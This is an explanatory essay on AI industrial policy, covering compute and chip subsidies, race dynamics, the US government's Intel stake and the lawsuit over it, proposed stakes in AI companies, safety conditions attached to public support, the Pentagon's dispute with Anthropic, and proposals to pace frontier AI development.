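Martin Weitzman showed in a 1974 paper that a limit on quantity is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a tax set slightly too low could let activity pass that point. If a model becomes dangerous above a certain capability, a rule against building it without safeguards would be more reliable than a tax. A tax works well when harm grows smoothly, as with electricity use.

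The rule applies to individual activities rather than to AI as a whole. A speech recogniser for Tamil may have a large B and a tiny H. Research on detecting hidden traps in models probably also has a large B, and companies keep little of it. A subsidy for compute is harder to judge because the same chips can train the speech recogniser or a dangerous frontier model.

### If a less careful rival would lead

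Governments can answer the case for limits by arguing that if a careful country holds back, a less careful one will build the same AI first, and everyone will face a greater danger. On this view, paying the careful country's companies to stay ahead reduces harm even though the technology is harmful.

A subsidy can reduce the risk of a disaster by making a more careful country more likely to lead in AI. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent if the careful country leads and 10 per cent if its rival does. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 6 per cent. A subsidy that raises the careful country's chances to 60 per cent cuts the risk to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 per cent.

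That calculation assumes the rival does not respond. If it speeds up too, and both sides cut their testing so that each risk rises by one percentage point, the total becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.2 per cent, and the subsidy has made the world less safe. In this example, more than 0.8 points of extra risk from racing cancels the benefit.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* in 2016. In their model, each team can move faster by skimping on safety. The danger grows with the number of teams. It also grows when teams know how strong their rivals are, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take risks. A team that is far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. The model therefore supports the rival argument only if a subsidy opens a wide gap, and the worst outcome is a subsidy that produces a close race.

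Leads in AI models are usually short, so part of the benefit of any subsidy for a better model reaches the rival within months. Leads in chips last longer because chips are much harder to copy. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) finds that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain, though trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

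If a government wants to hold a lead over a careless rival, export controls on chips make more sense than subsidies for model development, because they slow the rival without paying anyone to develop models faster. They also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and the advantage from the controls would shrink if it succeeded.

The argument also assumes that the leader will use its lead to be careful. A company with a six-month lead can use the time to test its model or to build a bigger one, and its shareholders may prefer the bigger model. Only a subsidy with safety conditions addresses this problem. The rival country probably also tells its taxpayers that it would be the more careful leader.

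An agreement to slow down together would avoid the race if each side could check that the other was complying. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is well suited to such checks because large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make the essential parts. Checking becomes harder as efficiency improves, because a smaller data centre can then do the same work.

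### Where the comparison holds

The resemblance to older industrial policy is strongest in the physical parts of AI. SemiAnalysis lists shortages of TSMC's advanced wafers, memory chips and gas turbines in early 2026. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as exceeding supply.

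Power equipment shows the same pattern. Barkr reports that developers in the most crowded parts of the American grid typically wait five to seven years for a connection, and that shortages of grid capacity and other parts have delayed about half of the data centres planned for 2026. It finds that an installed GPU with a secure power supply is worth more than the same GPU in a warehouse. These findings strengthen the case for subsidising grid equipment before chips.

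These industries resemble those in the historical record. Their plants take years to build, run for a long time and make a product that buyers can test. Costs fall as producers gain experience, and they fall strongly for chips. Goldberg and colleagues add that a government may want to pay for a second supplier even when a firm keeps all the benefit of its own learning, because the market, left alone, tends towards a few producers.

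The lesson about foreign technology also applies to AI. Goldberg and colleagues stress that knowledge crosses borders in the chip industry because companies choose to share it, and that they can also choose to cut a country off. A government that pays for a memory plant or an AI cluster depends on the firms that own the technology, as Taiwan depended on RCA in the 1970s. Its spending achieves much more if those firms are willing to sell.

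## What can a state ask for in return for its support?

A government that pays for a chip factory can attach conditions beyond building it. CHIPS Act contracts included milestones, clawbacks and a government share of unusually high profits, and since August 2025 the US government has often asked for shares in the company. Bargaining with AI companies is more complicated because the strongest can fund themselves, and the public may want safeguards from them more than money.

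### How Intel's grants became a stake

By August 2025 the Commerce Department had paid Intel $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion award. Intel had fallen behind TSMC and repeatedly delayed its Ohio fab. On 7 August President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China, and the two met at the White House on 11 August. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would become a shareholder.

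The government agreed to pay Intel the outstanding $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces. In return it got 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake. It has no board seat and votes with the directors on most matters. At the end of March 2026, Intel still held 149 million of these shares in escrow, half of them tied to future Secure Enclave payments.

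Whether taxpayers got a good deal depends on what Intel would have received anyway. If Intel was certain to earn the $8.9 billion, the government got the shares for money it would have had to pay anyway. If Intel had only an even chance, the government in effect paid about $4.5 billion for them. According to a shareholder's lawsuit, Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), Intel's finance chief called the award agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. But Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, thinks it plausible that Intel could no longer meet its commitments, which would have let Commerce demand money back.

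Harrell found that Commerce had sped up Intel's payments and agreed to treat the company's obligations under the award as discharged, as far as the law allows, apart from some to the Defense Department. Commerce also gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the first $2.2 billion. Intel says it is still spending more than $100 billion on its American sites, but the government has lost most of its power to reclaim its money if the company changes its plans.

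The strongest remaining condition is a five-year warrant that lets the government buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business. At the 6 November 2026 share price of $56.28, the warrant would be worth about $8.7 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That makes it costly for Intel to sell the fabs, which matters if the government mainly wants an American alternative to TSMC.

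Asking for shares also weakens a subsidy. Suppose a fab would lose its investors $1 billion without help, and the state offers a grant of $1.4 billion. The company then gains $400 million by building. If the state wants shares worth $1.4 billion in return, the fab still loses its investors $1 billion. Selling shares to the state at the market price helps only a company that can't raise the money elsewhere.

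The companies readiest to give a state equity in return for subsidies are usually those with the fewest alternatives. Intel may have been such a company in 2025, but TSMC was not. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Stocktwits' *US Reportedly Goes Selective In Taking Stakes In Big Chips*, TSMC discussed whether to return its subsidies if Washington asked for equity. Harrell writes that the Biden administration decided not to ask for equity because most chipmakers would have refused the money and kept building in Asia.

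### Intel's shares, customers and jobs since the deal

Intel's share price rose almost sevenfold, to a record $140.94 on 22 June 2026, making the government's shares worth about $61 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*. By 6 November they were worth about $24 billion, still 2.75 times what the government had put in. The $37 billion fall is more than all the direct funding Commerce had awarded to chip plants by July 2025.

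The biggest loss came on 30 October, when Intel's shares fell 29 per cent, their worst day in 52 years, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026). Intel had just issued a weak forecast, which Wheatley (2026), in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance*, links to a slowdown in the personal computer market. Yet revenue for the quarter had risen 21 per cent to $16.5 billion, and sales of data centre and AI products had risen 78 per cent, as Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports. Shares in the chip companies Arm and Marvell also reached record highs in June and then lost more than half their value, so much of the swing came from investors' changing view of AI.

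Ownership also gave officials a reason to find customers for Intel, which Todd Fisher's team at the CHIPS office had struggled to do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally promoted deals with Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Advisor Perspectives' *Apple is Giving Intel’s Turnaround Some Momentum* (2026). Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) cites another Journal report that Trump and Lutnick urged Apple's chief executive, who was lobbying against a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips, to use Intel's fabs.

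In June 2026 Trump said Intel had secured a deal to supply Apple, and Intel's shares rose 11 per cent that day, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* reports that Intel declined to comment on the announcement. Revenue at Intel's manufacturing arm was 58 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, but this includes work for Intel's other divisions, so it is weak evidence of outside demand.

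Fisher wanted buyers to take a chance on a second supplier, and political pressure may have produced trial orders that no buyer would have placed voluntarily. But the Commerce Department helps decide tariffs and has made awards to TSMC and Samsung, which compete with Intel for the same orders. Now that the government owns part of Intel, neither company can be sure that the department will treat it fairly.

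The deal did not save jobs. Intel had 85,100 employees at the end of 2025, down from 108,900 a year earlier, according to Fierce Sensors' *Intel lays off some data center group workers amid unit revenue growth*. Layoffs account for only part of the drop, because the earlier figure included several thousand staff of Altera, which Intel has since mostly sold, as Tom's Hardware explains. The government's stake did not cause the cuts. In July 2025, a month before the deal, Tan had already announced a plan to shrink the core workforce from 99,500 to 75,000, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Commerce had promised more than 30,000 jobs when it announced Intel's original award in 2024.

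### The shareholder's lawsuit

Harrell expected few legal challenges to such deals, because a company that has agreed to one is unlikely to sue. But in March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's directors. He argues that no law allows the government to acquire stock in a public company, so the contract is void. He also accuses the directors of giving in to extortion and of benefiting from the government's promise to vote with them.

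*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents reported by WIRED. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. According to the board's minutes, the terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

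Paisner also objects to Intel hiring the law firm Skadden as its legal adviser, because Skadden had promised Commerce $100 million of free legal work a few months earlier. Democrats in Congress have since asked the firm about the arrangement, according to Law360's *Dems Press Skadden On Trump Pro Bono Pact, Intel Deal Work*.

The case moved from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April, and Intel and Commerce asked the judge to dismiss it in May, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. Harrell thinks the government has a defensible reading of the CHIPS Act, which neither authorises nor forbids taking equity. In 2022 the Senate declined to adopt an amendment from Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required equity stakes. Harrell thinks releasing Intel from its building commitments is harder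 to reconcile with the spirit of a law meant to get fabs built.

### The wider portfolio and the case for stakes

The government also took a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it a say over decisions such as moving jobs, and bought a stake in the rare earth producer MP Materials. By summer 2026 researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, figures that two of its fellows, Patterson and Mallaby, discuss in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The Commerce Department made more than half of the deals, and the Defense and Energy departments and a federal development bank made the rest. The companies' fields include chips, nuclear power, quantum computing and healthcare. Commerce also wants a stake in each of the seven companies that it offered research money in July.

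Shortly before the Intel deal, Lutnick said, "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025). Shares avoid a weakness of the CHIPS Act's profit-sharing terms, which depended on companies' own forecasts. A shareholder with 10 per cent gains from the first extra dollar, whatever the company predicted. A stake can also reassure private investors, who will lend to a company more cheaply if they expect the state to steer customers towards it and keep it from failing.

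But the Cato Institute argues that the government's purchase of Intel shares diverted tens of billions of dollars from companies that might have used the money better, and that investors now weigh a company's political connections before buying its shares. The rise in Intel's share price doesn't settle whether Cato is right, because it could reflect expected profits or expected political favours.

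Patterson and Mallaby's most practical worry is that nobody has said when the government will sell its stakes. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government took about 60 per cent of General Motors and 92 per cent of the insurer AIG, with the approval of Congress, and had sold both holdings by about 2013. Today there is no comparable emergency, and no law covers the portfolio as a whole. If the government never sells, it will not realise its gain on Intel. But if it does sell, investors who bought because of the state's backing would have reason to sell too.

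They also fear that officials could steer deals to the president's friends or family, or protect a company in the government's portfolio against the national interest. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for the government's stakes. Mallaby wants Congress to add rules against conflicts of interest.

### OpenAI's 5 per cent and Sanders's 50 per cent

In 2026 OpenAI offered the government a 5 per cent stake, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that other AI companies do the same. This bargain differs from Intel's because the United States already has plenty of AI companies and most can raise money, so the stake wouldn't pay for anything that investors had refused to fund. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. If AI replaces a lot of labour, those gains could go mainly to the owners of the machines. The richest 1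 per cent of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the bottom half own 2.5 per cent.

Mallaby suspects another motive. He thinks OpenAI's finances are weaker than they look, and that a government stake would be a sign to investors, ahead of a share listing, that public contracts will follow. If he is right, the stake would be a cheaper version of the loan guarantee that OpenAI's finance chief suggested and then withdrew in 2025.

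Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and board seats. If an AI company is worth $800 billion, Altman's 5 per cent would be $40 billion, or about $120 per American, and Sanders's 50 per cent would be $400 billion, or about $1,200 per American. Americans would receive no cash until the government sold shares or the company paid dividends.

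A tax that happens only once takes wealth that already exists, so it need not discourage future investment, but it is hard to convince investors that it won't be repeated. Someone deciding whether to fund the next AI company would have to allow for the possibility of a second tax, and might invest elsewhere. A voluntary 5 per cent avoids that problem, but companies can also use it to buy favour.

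In summer 2026 both ideas were still proposals, and Patterson expected Congress to do little before the November elections. Sanders then turned to stopping the technology, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, November 2026). The bill has not become law.

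Both ownership plans would create a conflict of interest that the Intel stake did not, because the government may have to restrict AI to protect the public. If the state owned a half share in AI companies worth $3 trillion in total, a safety rule that cut their value by 10 per cent would cost the Treasury $150 billion. Part of this conflict already exists, because the Commerce Department holds the Intel shares and also runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models.

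### Safeguards in return for permits, chips or contracts

A government can ask for safeguards without owning anything. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration offered developers federal land and faster permits for large data centres. In return, they had to meet security standards and let officials evaluate the national security risks of models they built there. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one that speeds up permits without those conditions. The original order didn't last long enough for anyone to learn whether companies would have accepted its terms.

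A company will accept a condition if meeting it costs less than the support is worth. Hyperscalers have little need for money and value time more. By OpenAI's figures, a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion, and some 65 per cent of that might go on servers and networking. If this equipment sits without power for six months, it loses about $2.7 billion of its value, assuming its cost is spread evenly over six years. A developer in that position would gladly spend a few hundred million dollars on security to get power sooner. Universities and start-ups do want subsidised chips, but they rarely train the models that most need safeguards.

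Permits are risky to trade for safety tests, though, because the neighbours they protect get nothing if officials waive them. The federal government could more fairly offer things it controls itself, such as land, staff to process applications and priority in its own reviews.

Security is the easiest condition to justify. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Developers already guard their weights because they are valuable. But if a foreign government steals a dangerous model, much of the damage falls on other people, so a company will tend to spend too little on preventing theft. A security requirement is therefore likely to change what companies do.

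Some companies already accept outside testing without any subsidy. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let a US government institute test their models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders.

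Voluntary access depends on the company's goodwill. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). Whoever is right, a contract specifying what evaluators may see and whom employees may talk to would leave less room for such disputes.

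Independent researchers have less access than government testers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue or ban people who probe their models in good faith. This promise would be a small burden on a company, so a government could reasonably demand it even in return for modest support.

A firm can avoid any of these conditions, like an equity stake, by refusing the support. The developer that takes safety least seriously has the most reason to refuse, so conditions may bind the careful companies but not the one that causes the most concern. Legislation avoids this problem because it applies whether or not a firm takes public money. Since August 2025, for example, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

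### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Public contracts give a state leverage even over companies that want no subsidy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The Pentagon has much more leverage through its power to designate a company a supply-chain risk, which can shut the company out of defence work, including as a supplier to other contractors.

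It used that tool against Anthropic, which had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

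*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, analyses the court rulings on Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

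The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that an army can't rely on a tool its supplier might restrict in the middle of a war. A government could act on that concern by buying from someone else. Designating the company a risk goes further, because the company also loses business with other customers. Nearly every developer that keeps its weights private can change its models after selling access to them, so the majority's reasoning could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. A developer that wants military customers now has reason to promise less about how it will limit its models.

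A state could use its purchasing power to require outside testing or better security from AI companies. In practice, the conditions depend on current politics. A July 2025 order from President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Conditions that Congress writes into law are harder for a new administration to reverse, and companies can plan for them.

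### Speeding AI up and slowing it down

The US government is trying to get data centres and fabs built faster, while some of the people building AI want it to slow their work. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking Washington to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown.

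In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The law would offer no subsidy, so companies could not avoid it by declining one. But it would shorten the leading companies' head start. If a rival needs about five months to catch up, as Zhipu did with one of Anthropic's models in 2026, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up 40 to 60 per cent of that time. The wait would apply to American competitors but not Chinese ones.

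*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry has a sound basis. If compliance cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15 per cent of its annualised third-quarter revenue, while a developer with sales of $500 million would pay 20 per cent. Rules that apply only at the frontier would spare most small companies, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still pay the full cost.

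A rule can favour large companies and still reduce a danger, so the charge doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Capture is more likely if the leading developers write the tests, supply the evaluators or choose the threshold at which the rules begin. It is less likely if the government can block those developers' own training runs, a power that Amodei's plan includes. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the September call for a slowdown. They may have wanted to protect their established companies, or they may know the technology well enough to see a real danger.

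Developers also disagree about what to measure. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A law that fixed one measure would have the same problem as South Korea's 95 per cent target.

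The companies would also take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same wait for every frontier developer would largely remove the need for an exemption, because each company would be following the law instead of a deal with its rivals.
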